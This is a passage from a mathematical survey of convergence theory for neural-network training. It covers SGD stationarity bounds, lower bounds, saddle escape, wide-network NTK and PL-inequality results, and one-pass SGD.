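Only the second term depends on the subset $A$. The $2^d$ parity functions are orthogonal to one another, so for any single weight, the squares of this term sum over all subsets to the mean square of $\partial f/\partial w_j$. The average square is therefore $2^{-d}$ times that mean square. For $d=50$, the part of the gradient that carries information about the target is typically 30 million times smaller than the gradient of the output, and detecting it above the sampling noise takes about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, examples. These estimates hold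 for every architecture and at every point in weight space.

The data contain ample information to identify $A$. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which signs belong to $A$, and Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from about 60 examples. The difficulty comes from using averaged gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) accordingly treats noisy gradient descent as an algorithm that gets information about the target only through noisy estimates of its correlation with functions of the input.

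Streaming SGD with one example per step is not strictly an algorithm that uses only averages over examples, because each gradient depends on a single input and label. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that this makes a great difference in principle. For any problem that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, there are a polynomial-size network and a starting point from which SGD learns it too. Their network is built so that its weight updates carry out the other algorithm's computation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to learn parities.

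### What hardness leaves possible

Worst-case hardness results rule out a theorem that guarantees low error on new data from a practical number of examples, for every target a small network can represent and every input distribution. They don't rule out weaker guarantees, or strong guarantees under further assumptions.

The weakest guarantee, that the gradient approaches zero, is consistent with these results because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and bad local minima. With suitable step sizes, this guarantee can be proved for smooth networks of any size.

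Reaching the lowest training loss is easy if the network may grow with the data. A hidden layer with one ReLU neuron per example can fit any $n$ distinct inputs, and the weights can be found by solving $n$ linear equations. The hardness results of Blum and Rivest and of Manurangsi and Reichman do not apply, because they are for networks of fixed size. However, a network fitted this way may still predict poorly. On 1,000 examples of a parity over 50 signs, it would fit every label but do little better than guessing on new inputs.

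Low error on new data requires assumptions about the target. If the unknown subset contains only 3 of 100 signs, there are 161,700 candidates instead of $2^{100}$. By the same calculation, the signal can then be about 1/400 of the gradient's size, which about 160,000 examples can resolve. For Gaussian inputs, the information exponent plays a similar role by measuring how weak the first useful signal is. The hard cases are also hard only on average over the candidates or for specially constructed data. Images and text may be very different from these cases, but no theorem yet describes what makes images and text learnable.

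## Convergence to a stationary point in networks of any size

Convexity is not needed to prove that SGD reaches a small gradient. The proof has three premises. The population risk $R$ is smooth with constant $L$ and has a finite lowest value. Each example is fresh, so the gradient $g_t$ on it equals $\nabla R(w_t)$ on average. The variance of $g_t$ is at most $\sigma^2$. Smoothness places $R$ below a parabola around the current weights:

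$$R(v)\le R(w)+\nabla R(w)\cdot(v-w)+\tfrac L2\|v-w\|^2 .$$

Put the update $v=w_t-\eta g_t$ into this and average over the new example. Since the mean of $\|g_t\|^2$ is at most $\|\nabla R(w_t)\|^2+\sigma^2$,

$$\mathbb E\,R(w_{t+1})\le\mathbb E\,R(w_t)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}2\Big)\mathbb E\|\nabla R(w_t)\|^2+\frac{L\eta^2\sigma^2}2 .$$

With $\sigma=0$ and $\eta<2/L$ this is the descent lemma. With noise the risk may rise, but on average by no more than the last term. If $\eta\le1/L$, the bracket is at least $\tfrac12$. Adding up $n$ steps cancels the intermediate risks, and with $\Delta$ for the gap between the starting risk and the lowest possible risk,

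$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E\|\nabla R(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta n}+L\eta\sigma^2 .$$

As in the convex bound, the step size trades off the two terms. Once $n$ is large enough that the best step size is below $1/L$, that choice gives a bound of $2\sigma\sqrt{2L\Delta/n}$, so a typical gradient length of $\varepsilon$ takes $8L\Delta\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ examples. With $L=\Delta=\sigma=1$, that is 80,000 examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 800 million for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Gradient descent without noise needs only $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or 20,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

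This is the argument of Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. Their algorithm outputs one of the visited weight vectors at random, because finding the one with the smallest gradient would require estimating every gradient. Making a single run fail with probability at most $p$ can multiply the number of examples needed by up to $1/p^2$. Ghadimi and Lan reduce this by making several independent runs and comparing the gradients at their outputs on fresh data. Eight runs are enough for $p=1\%$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the total number of examples grows only like $\ln(1/p)$. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$ leaves the rate unchanged.

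### No better rate without a further assumption

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, in the worst case, any algorithm with access to a smooth function only through unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ of them to find an $\varepsilon$-stationary point. SGD matches this bound, so it is optimal in this setting.

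The exponent is lower under a stronger assumption called mean-squared smoothness, where the gradient on a single example also changes little, in mean square over the examples, when the weights move a short distance. An algorithm can then use variance reduction. It computes the gradient on each new example at both the current and the previous weights, and adds the difference to a running estimate of the full gradient. The difference has little noise because the weights have barely moved, and an occasional large batch stops errors from building up. As Chen and colleagues recount, an early version called SVRG needs $\varepsilon^{-10/3}$ examples, and the later SPIDER and SARAH need $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Arjevani and colleagues showed that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is the best possible under this assumption. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is a million examples, compared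 with a hundred million at the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate without the assumption.

### Curvature that grows with the weights

Networks don't satisfy the smoothness assumption because, as the two-weight network showed, their curvature is unbounded. The variance of the gradient is also unbounded.

Researchers have tried to weaken the premise. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness, which requires the curvature to be at most $L_0+L_1\|\nabla R\|$. This allows higher curvature where the gradient is larger, and an algorithm can compensate by taking shorter steps there. Later versions replace the linear bound with other increasing functions of the gradient or the loss. Mu and Klabjan object that these conditions rest on experiments and that the losses of deep networks do not satisfy them. The two-weight network confirms this. At $(a,1/a)$ the gradient and the loss are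 both zero but the curvature can be arbitrarily large, so no function of the gradient or the loss can bound it.

The size of the weights can. In a network with $m$ layers, the derivative of the output with respect to one layer's weights contains the product of the other $m-1$ layers. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian multiplies two such derivatives, so it grows like the power $2m-2$ of the weights, which is the degree of Mu and Klabjan's polynomial. Let $W$ be all the weights together and $\hat R$ the training loss. In full, their bound is that between any two weight settings $W$ and $W'$ the gradient changes by at most $\|W'-W\|$ times

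$$C\,\big(1+\sqrt{\hat R(W)}\big)\sum_{j+k\le2m-2}\|W\|^j\,\|W'\|^k .$$

The activations must be smooth and grow at most linearly, which allows tanh, softplus and GELU (a smoothed ReLU) but not ReLU. The loss must be smooth in the network's output, as squared loss and binary cross-entropy are.

A usable step size must not depend on where the step will land. Integrating the bound along the segment from $W$ to $W'$ replaces the powers of $\|W'\|$ by powers of the step's length, which are harmless if the step is short. Mu and Klabjan take

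$$\eta_t=\frac1{\rho\,\big(1+\sqrt{\hat R(W_t)}\big)\big(1+\|W_t\|+\dots+\|W_t\|^{2m-2}\big)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is a constant, and show that every step then lowers the training loss by at least $\frac{\eta_t}{2m}\|\nabla\hat R(W_t)\|^2$.

### The exponent $1/m$

Adding up these decreases gives $\sum_t\eta_t\|\nabla\hat R(W_t)\|^2\le2m\hat R(W_0)$. The smallest squared gradient norm in $T$ steps is therefore at most $2m\hat R(W_0)/S_T$, where $S_T$ is the sum of the step sizes. It remains to show that $S_T$ goes to infinity even though the steps shrink as the weights grow.

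Mu and Klabjan do this by induction on the size of the weights. A shorter calculation, ignoring constants, leads to the same exponent. The distance travelled is at most $\sum_t\eta_t\|\nabla\hat R(W_t)\|$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

$$\sqrt{S_T}\;\sqrt{2m\hat R(W_0)} .$$

The weights thus grow no faster than $\sqrt{S_T}$, so the step size is at least of order $S_T^{-(m-1)}$. The sum of the step sizes, $S_T$, therefore grows at least as fast as $T^{1/m}$, and the smallest squared gradient falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/m}$, for any width, depth, starting point and dataset.

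The rate is $1/\sqrt T$ for two layers and $T^{-1/10}$ for ten. With ten layers, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps, and reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many. If the weights stay within a bounded region, a constant step size works and the rate is $1/T$ at every depth. The slower rates come from allowing for weights that grow without limit.

The constant $\rho$ is also very large, since it grows in proportion to the width and exponentially with depth. For a four-layer GELU network on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, $\rho$ is at least 27 billion, so the guaranteed step is below $10^{-10}$. Mu and Klabjan therefore kept the form of the formula in their experiments but tuned the constant. They trained GELU networks of width 512 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and batches of 512. The adaptive step started large and shrank as the weights grew, and training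 converged faster and more steadily than with constant steps of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. These results support the rule for scaling steps, but the theorem does not cover minibatch training.

In a second experiment, Mu and Klabjan tested whether depth itself slows training. Deeper networks usually also have more weights, so they built networks whose later layers reuse part of the first layer's weight matrix, which keeps the number of weights fixed. Deeper networks converged more slowly with either kind of step, except for the two-layer network. Its loss fell quickly and then levelled off at a higher value than the others. Over 1,000 epochs its weights kept growing while the loss stayed flat, as if the run were heading for a stationary point at infinity. Mu and Klabjan interpret the trend with depth as a sign that the exponent is real, at least for this wider class of models, but they have no lower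 bound and leave the question open.

The theorem bounds the gradient but not the loss. With tanh activations and no biases, a network whose weights all start at zero has zero gradient, so gradient descent never moves and the theorem holds from the first step. The theorem also covers only full-batch descent on stored data. Each step of a streaming run adds the noise term $L\eta^2\sigma^2/2$, where $L$ and $\sigma$ both grow with the weights. The noise moves the weights even where the true gradient is zero. The starting loss then no longer limits the sum of $\eta_t\|\nabla\hat R(W_t)\|^2$, so the argument that the weights grow slowly fails.

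### Transformers, wide layers and Adam

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers far more architectures. Functions with polynomial bounds on growth and smoothness still have such bounds after they are added, multiplied or composed, so it is enough to check each building block. Attention, convolution, normalisation and residual connections all have such bounds, and so do transformers built from them.

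Wang also reaches a stronger conclusion, for full-batch descent on squared loss. Stack the gradients of the network's outputs on all $N$ training examples into a matrix $J$. The gradient of the training loss is $J^{\mathsf T}$ times the vector of errors, divided by $N$. If the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, it can vanish only when every error is zero. With $\mu_t$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ at step $t$,

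$$\|\nabla\hat R(W_t)\|^2\ge\frac{2\mu_t}N\,\hat R(W_t) .$$

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the loss gap by the squared gradient, but with a constant that changes during the run. The activations are analytic, meaning a power series represents them near every point. An analytic function that is not identically zero vanishes only on a set of zero volume, so $\mu_t$ is positive for almost every starting point. Outside that set, every stationary point fits the data perfectly.

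Wang's sufficient condition is that the last hidden layer has more neurons than the number of examples times the data dimension. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images this is about 154 million neurons, and Mu and Klabjan remark that such a width never occurs in practice. In a stream the number of examples has no limit, so no network of fixed size meets the condition. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, because $\mu_t$ may shrink toward zero.

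Wang must also keep the weights in a bounded region. The proof uses a relaxed form of the convex inequality, in which the gradient may point away from a chosen stationary point $W^*$, but only to a limited extent:

$$\nabla\hat R(W)\cdot(W-W^*)\ge-c\,\|\nabla\hat R(W)\|^2 .$$

Within a ball of radius $r$ around $W^*$, this holds automatically with $c=r/\varepsilon$ as long as the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$. But this default value of $c$ can force a small step. If the starting loss is 1, the starting distance is small and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it leads to a ball of radius about 400, and the constant step must be small enough for the sharpest point in that ball. Wang argues that realistic landscapes are less restrictive, and estimates that under standard initialisation the allowed step depends on the depth and the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices, not on the largest width.

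Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, assume that the weights stay bounded. Under this assumption, they show that the weights converge to a single stationary point for eleven optimisers, including momentum, RMSprop and Adam. This is stronger than showing that the gradient tends to zero, since the weights could then still drift forever.

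The stronger result relies on the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which analytic losses satisfy near every stationary point. It generalises the PL inequality by allowing other powers of the loss gap, here the gap between the loss and its value at the stationary point. The gap raised to some power $\theta<1$ is at most a constant times the gradient's length. For plain gradient descent, the gap raised to the power $1-\theta$ then falls at each step by at least a fixed multiple of the distance moved. That quantity cannot fall below zero, so the path has finite length and converges to a point.

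Ibragimov and Jentzen use steps proportional to $t^{-\nu}$ with $\nu$ between $\tfrac34$ and 1. Their bound on the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks like $t^{-(1-\nu)}$, which is slower than $t^{-1/4}$, so 10,000 times as many steps reduce the bound by less than a factor of ten. The bound's constant factor is unknown, and the theorem requires exact gradients. The theorem's main assumption appears to fail in the two-layer run whose weights kept growing.

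### Leaving saddle points

At a strict saddle the gradient is zero but the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss decreases in some direction. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent on a smooth function, with a step size below $1/L$ and a random start, has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. The nearby points that converge to the saddle lie on a surface of lower dimension, like the line $b=-a$ in the two-weight network, which has zero volume. At this step size, each update is an invertible smooth map of the weight space, and its inverse maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The starting points that eventually reach the surface therefore also have zero volume.

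The theorem does not bound the time this takes. In 2017, Du and colleagues constructed functions on which gradient descent passes close to one saddle after another and needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension. In the same year, Jin and colleagues showed that adding a little noise prevents this. Their algorithm makes a small random jump whenever the gradient is small. Two starting points that differ slightly along the escape direction move apart exponentially fast, so they cannot both stay stuck. The points from which the algorithm would stay stuck therefore form a very thin slab, which a random jump almost certainly misses.

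If the Hessian changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved, this method finds a point where the gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$ and no Hessian eigenvalue is below $-\sqrt{M\varepsilon}$. Up to logarithmic factors, it takes on the order of $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ steps, as plain gradient descent does, and the number of steps depends on the dimension only logarithmically.

In streaming SGD, the sampling noise can replace the random jumps. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Fang and colleagues that SGD finds such a point in about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ examples. This bound is lower than $\varepsilon^{-4}$ because the proof also assumes a smooth Hessian. Momentum does not improve the bound in the worst case.

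The definition of a strict saddle is too narrow for deep networks. Adding a third layer to the two-weight example gives the loss $\tfrac12(abc-1)^2$, whose Hessian is zero at the origin because $abc$ has no second-order terms there. The origin therefore passes the second-order test with a loss of $\tfrac12$, although the loss falls along $(1,1,1)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and all three weights starting at one millionth, gradient descent needs about ten million steps to move away from the origin, compared with about 145 for two layers. Bad local minima, such as those that Safran and Shamir found, also pass the test.

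### Gradients averaged over a neighbourhood

ReLU networks have kinks, where a small gradient is the wrong target. For example, $|w|$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at its minimum, so no nearby point has a small gradient, but the slopes on the two sides average to zero. A natural target is therefore a set of points within distance $\delta$ of one another whose average gradient has norm at most $\varepsilon$.

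Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona found in 2023 that regret bounds for convex problems lead directly to such points. Their method is called online-to-non-convex conversion. Let an online algorithm choose the movement $v_t$, so that $w_t=w_{t-1}+v_t$. The change in risk is exactly the average of $\nabla R\cdot v_t$ along the segment between the two weight vectors. So pick a random point on the segment and let $g_t$ be the gradient on a fresh example there. Then

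$$\mathbb E[g_t\cdot v_t]=\mathbb E\big[R(w_t)-R(w_{t-1})\big] ,$$

with no approximation and no use of smoothness. The left side is a linear loss in $v_t$, and linear losses are convex whatever the shape of $R$.

Run online gradient descent on these losses for a block of $k$ steps, with movements of length at most $b$. If the gradients are no longer than $G$, the regret against any fixed movement is at most $bG\sqrt k$. The best fixed movement in hindsight points straight against the sum of the gradients and has a total loss of $-b\,\|\sum_tg_t\|$. Comparing the two and dividing by $bk$,

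$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1k\sum_tg_t\Big\|\le\frac{\text{expected drop in risk over the block}}{bk}+\frac G{\sqrt k} .$$

Sampling noise adds at most another $G/\sqrt k$ when we replace $g_t$ by the true gradient. All points of a block lie within $\delta=bk$ of one another, and the drops over all blocks sum to at most $\Delta$. With $k=16G^2/\varepsilon^2$, the total is $32\,\Delta G^2/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ examples, or 320,000 for $\Delta=G=1$ and $\delta=\varepsilon=0.1$.

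The earlier rates are special cases. If $R$ is smooth, gradients at points within distance $\varepsilon/L$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta=\varepsilon/L$ suffices and the count is again of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. If the Hessian is also smooth, $\delta$ can be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the count falls to order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$. The conversion applies to ReLU networks and streaming data, but it still requires a bound $G$ on the gradients, which holds for a network only while its weights stay bounded.

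### Residual networks and the best linear predictor

None of these theorems limits the loss at the point they find, except Wang's, which needs an enormous layer. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, obtains a limit for networks of any width by comparing them with a simpler model. The network has a residual connection, which adds the input back to the output of the hidden layers:

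$$z=w\cdot\big(x+Vf_\theta(x)\big) .$$

Here $f_\theta$ can be any network with weights $\theta$, $V$ is a matrix and $w$ a vector. The loss must be convex and twice differentiable in $z$, with derivatives that are well behaved on bounded regions. Shamir proves that every local minimum then has a loss no higher than that of the best linear predictor on the same data.

The proof recovers the tangent inequality of the convex case. Let $u$ be the weights of any linear predictor, and suppose $w\ne0$. Consider changing $w$ in the direction $w-u$ and $V$ in the direction $w\,u^{\mathsf T}V/\|w\|^2$. To first order, the output changes by

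$$(w-u)\cdot(x+Vf_\theta(x))+u\cdot Vf_\theta(x)=z-u\cdot x .$$

The opposite direction moves the prediction toward that of the linear predictor on every input. Since the loss is convex in the output, the inner product of the negative gradient with this direction is at least the network's loss minus the linear predictor's, so the gradient is nonzero wherever the network has the higher loss. This direction does not exist at $w=0$, where Shamir shows instead that a network with a higher loss than the linear predictor has either a nonzero gradient or a direction of negative curvature.

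This result describes the loss landscape, but gradient descent may still do badly in it. Shamir's example is the loss $\tfrac12\big(w(1+\epsilon v)-1\big)^2$ with a small fixed $\epsilon$. At $w=0$, $v=-1/\epsilon$, the gradient is zero and the only negative curvature is $-\epsilon$, yet the loss is $\tfrac12$, while a linear predictor fits perfectly. For $\epsilon=0.001$, this saddle is 1,000 units from the origin and almost flat. Penalising large weights is not a safe remedy because it can create bad local minima that the original loss lacked.

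A small change to the architecture lets us prove a theorem about SGD itself. The input also connects directly to the output, so that $z=w\cdot x+v\cdot f_\theta(x)$, and projection keeps the weights in a bounded region. For fixed $\theta$ the output is linear in $(w,v)$, so the loss on each example is convex in these weights. The regret bound holds even when an adversary picks each convex loss, so it still applies as training changes $\theta$. The comparator $(u,0)$ ignores $f_\theta$, so its loss is always that of the linear predictor $u$.

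With high probability, one pass of SGD over $n$ fresh examples therefore visits a weight vector whose population risk exceeds that of the best linear predictor in the region by at most order $1/\sqrt n$. This bounds the error on new data for a network of any depth. However, the bound shows no benefit from the hidden layers, since SGD on the linear part alone, with $v$ fixed at zero, has a guarantee of the same order.

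## Wide networks that stay close to their initial weights

A theorem about small gradients becomes a theorem about the loss if the gradient can be small only where the loss is near its lowest value. The PL inequality, which Wang's proof used with a constant that changes during the run, makes this condition precise. A function $f$ with lowest value $f^*$ satisfies it with constant $\mu>0$ if, at every $w$,

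$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(f(w)-f^*\big).$$

If $f$ is also $L$-smooth, gradient descent with $\eta\le1/L$ converges geometrically:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(w_{t+1})-f^*&\le f(w_t)-f^*-\tfrac\eta2\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2\\
&\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\big(f(w_t)-f^*\big),\\
\text{so}\quad f(w_t)-f^*&\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\big(f(w_0)-f^*\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the descent lemma, the second is the PL inequality, and the third applies the second $t$ times. With $\eta\mu=0.01$, a thousand steps reduce the gap by a factor of about 23,000.

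Nothing here requires convexity. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that the PL inequality also allows the minimisers to form a curved set, which convexity forbids. The two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ is an example. Half its squared gradient equals $a^2+b^2$ times the loss, so the inequality holds with constant $\mu$ at every point at least $\sqrt\mu$ away from the origin and fails only near the saddle there.

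### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with squared loss on $n$ stored examples, the constant comes from the output gradients, as in Wang's proof. Let $u$ be the vector of the network's $n$ outputs, $y$ the vector of targets, and $\hat R=\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$ the training loss, here a sum and not an average. With $J$ again the matrix whose rows are the output gradients,

$$\|\nabla\hat R\|^2=(u-y)^{\mathsf T}K\,(u-y)\ge2\,\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\hat R,\qquad K=JJ^{\mathsf T}.$$

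The $n\times n$ matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the output gradients on examples $i$ and $j$, and it measures how much a step that corrects the error on example $i$ changes the output on example $j$. If some weights fit the data exactly and the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive, that eigenvalue serves as the PL constant.

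For a linear predictor, $K$ contains the inner products of the inputs and never changes, but for a network it changes with the weights, so its smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero during training. That eigenvalue is zero from the start if there are fewer weights than examples, and *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the inequality then fails for some targets whatever the weights are.

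The inequality does not have to hold everywhere. With infinitely small steps, $\sqrt{\hat R}$ falls by at least $\sqrt{\mu/2}$ for each unit of distance the weights travel. Since it cannot fall below zero, the whole path has length at most

$$\sqrt{2\hat R(w_0)/\mu}\,.$$

A PL inequality on a slightly larger ball around the starting point is enough, because the iterates never leave that ball.

### Why width keeps the kernel still

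With $m$ hidden neurons, the two-weight network has output $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_ra_rb_r$, and its kernel is the number $\frac1m\sum_r(a_r^2+b_r^2)$. If all the weights start as independent standard Gaussians, the kernel starts near 2. With $m=10{,}000$, the weight vector has length about 141. If the starting error is 1, the weights travel at most about 0.7, which changes the kernel by at most 0.02. With $m=1$, a movement of 0.7 could take the weights to the saddle, where the kernel is zero.

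The proofs for wide networks all show that the weights stay in a small region around their initial values. Because the network is wide, the kernel is nearly constant in this region. A nearly constant kernel makes the loss fall geometrically, so the weights travel only a short distance and remain in the region. This reasoning assumes what it sets out to show, so the proofs use contradiction to make it rigorous. If the weights left the region at some first moment, the loss would have fallen geometrically until then, and the weights could not have travelled far enough to reach the edge.

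Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved the limiting case for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at a random start converges to a fixed function of the inputs, given by an explicit formula, and stays there for any fixed training time. With squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel then decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. If the inputs have equal length and the activation is not a polynomial, the limiting kernel is positive definite, so all its eigenvalues on distinct examples are positive.

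A network in this limit is a linear predictor in disguise:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

A wide network that stays close to its initial weights behaves approximately like a linear model. The model's features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, computed at the initial weights, so training doesn't change them. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) describes this behavior. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called such training "lazy" in 2019.

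### How wide a network must be

The limit theorem gives no finite width. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, found one for two-layer ReLU networks,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^ma_r\max(0,w_r\cdot x),$$

with fixed random signs $a_r$, so that gradient descent changes only the first layer. Inputs have length 1. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. With width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ and infinitely small steps, the training loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$, with probability $1-\delta$ over the random start.

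The exponents in the width condition come from bounding how far each neuron moves and how much that movement changes the kernel. In this network $K_{ij}$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs, so the kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off. A neuron that moves less than $\rho$ can change state on a given input only if its initial score there was below $\rho$ in absolute value, which has probability at most $0.8\rho$. With probability $1-\delta$, the total change over all $n^2$ entries is therefore at most of order $n^2\rho/\delta$. Keeping this below $\lambda_0/4$ requires $\rho$ of order $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. Because the loss falls geometrically, each neuron moves a distance at most of order $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt{\delta m})$. This is smaller than the permitted $\rho$ once $m$ exceeds the order of $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$.

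For 1,000 examples, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, and the dependence on the eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ increases the required width further. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, quote a general lower bound on $\lambda_0$ of $\theta/(100n^2)$, where $\theta$ is the smallest distance between any input and another input or its negative. With only this bound, the required width grows like $n^{14}$.

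For deep networks with $H$ layers and $n$ training examples, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires a width of order $n^4\,2^{O(H)}$, or $n^4H^2$ with residual connections. It reports that a concurrent theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song requires a width of $n^{30}H^{30}\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss. For very deep fully connected networks, their required width grows more slowly with depth, and their theorem also covers SGD. For a million examples, $n^4$ is $10^{24}$ and $n^{30}$ is $10^{180}$. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reduces the required width for deep ReLU networks to linear in $n$.

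Cross-entropy needs far less width, because the outputs only need the correct sign. Ji and Telgarsky study the same two-layer ReLU network. They assume a margin $\gamma>0$, meaning that some fixed way of moving the neurons moves the output on every example toward its correct label at a rate of at least $\gamma$. The comparator in the proof lies at a distance of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ from the initial weights, plus a term that depends only logarithmically on $n$. The rest of the proof is the distance argument for linear predictors, which carries over as it did for the leaky ReLU network.

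The required width is

$$m\ge\frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8}\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\Big)^2 .$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 examples, the required width is about $8\times10^{14}$ neurons. A million examples with the same margin would raise it by only a quarter, because the width now depends only weakly on $n$ and mainly on the margin. But for random labels the margin shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so the width again grows as a power of $n$.

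### The PL inequality without a constant kernel

Liu and colleagues generalized the loop argument. They use PL*, a version of the inequality that measures the loss from zero and need only hold in a region. If PL* holds in a large enough ball around the initial weights, the ball contains weights that fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent converges geometrically to such weights.

For deep networks with smooth activations, the second derivatives of the output within distance $\rho$ of a random start are at most of order $\rho^{3H}/\sqrt m$, where $H$ now counts the hidden layers. This bounds the change in the kernel. The resulting width is of order

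$$\frac{n}{\mu^{6H+2}(\lambda_0-\mu)^2}$$

for any PL constant $\mu<\lambda_0$. With three hidden layers and $\mu=\lambda_0/2$, halving $\lambda_0$ multiplies the required width by four million. The formula also treats the starting error as a constant, although $\|u-y\|$ normally grows like $\sqrt n$.

This method can work even if the kernel changes during training. If a nonlinear function acts on the network's output, the kernel can change substantially even at infinite width, but the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays positive as long as the function's slope stays bounded away from zero.

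Liu and colleagues also prove geometric convergence for minibatch SGD with a constant step on stored data. A constant step works because a perfect fit leaves no noise, as in linear regression. Models with roughly as many weights as data points may fit the data only approximately, so for these they propose a weaker condition, which requires the inequality only while the loss exceeds some $\varepsilon$. They conjecture that many large models satisfy this condition until training stops.

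*Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (2022) takes a different route. It asks for the strong convexity inequality

$$\hat R(w')\ge\hat R(w)+\nabla\hat R(w)\cdot(w'-w)+\tfrac\alpha2\|w'-w\|^2$$

only for $w'$ in a chosen set around the current weights $w$. Minimising the right side over $w'$ gives the PL inequality again, with the lowest loss in that set in place of the global minimum. The analysis lets each weight matrix move a fixed distance in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. In ordinary Euclidean length this permits up to $\sqrt m$ times more movement.

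### A fixed width and large output weights

Convergence can also be proved without large width. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2022; revised September 2026) proves it for a network of any fixed width and depth. The theorem requires linearly independent inputs, so the input dimension must be at least the number of examples. The activations must be smooth, strictly increasing, and zero at zero. Training starts with zero biases, zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and sufficiently large positive weights in the output layer. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then drives the squared training loss to zero at a geometric rate.

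At this starting point the output is zero on every input, so the starting loss does not depend on the output weights. The first layer's gradients and the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel both grow with the output weights. Large enough output weights therefore make the bound on the path length small, as extreme width does in the other proofs. The positive hidden weights prevent cancellation between paths through the network. In Chatterjee's experiments, training from this starting point was much faster than from random starts at the same width.

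If the inputs are linearly independent, a linear predictor can also fit any targets exactly. The theorem is therefore about optimising a nonlinear model on data that a linear one could fit. It covers only full-batch training, and the inputs in a long enough stream can't be linearly independent, because there are more examples than input dimensions.

### Fresh examples and new data

Streaming data weakens the PL inequality. For the average loss over $n$ examples, the PL constant is $\lambda_{\min}(K)/n$. In the network of Du and colleagues, the eigenvalues of $K$ average about $\tfrac12$, so this constant is at most about $1/(2n)$, or $5\times10^{-7}$ for a million examples. For the population risk, an infinite sequence of eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ with sum $\tfrac12$ replaces those of $K$, and these eigenvalues have no positive lower bound. SGD quickly learns the parts of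 the target along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and slowly learns the rest, as it does in linear regression, where the effective dimension counts the learned directions.

Xu and Zhu (2021), in *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks*, analyse this case directly, with squared loss, noisy targets, and a fresh example at each step. The step size is $\theta/(t+1)$ with $\theta<\tfrac14$. After $t$ examples, and for any $k$, their bound on the root-mean-square error has three parts:

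- the starting error multiplied by a factor of about $t^{-\theta\lambda_k}$;
- the part of the starting error beyond the first $k$ eigenfunctions, which the bound does not reduce;
- a floor roughly proportional to $\theta$, which more data does not lower.

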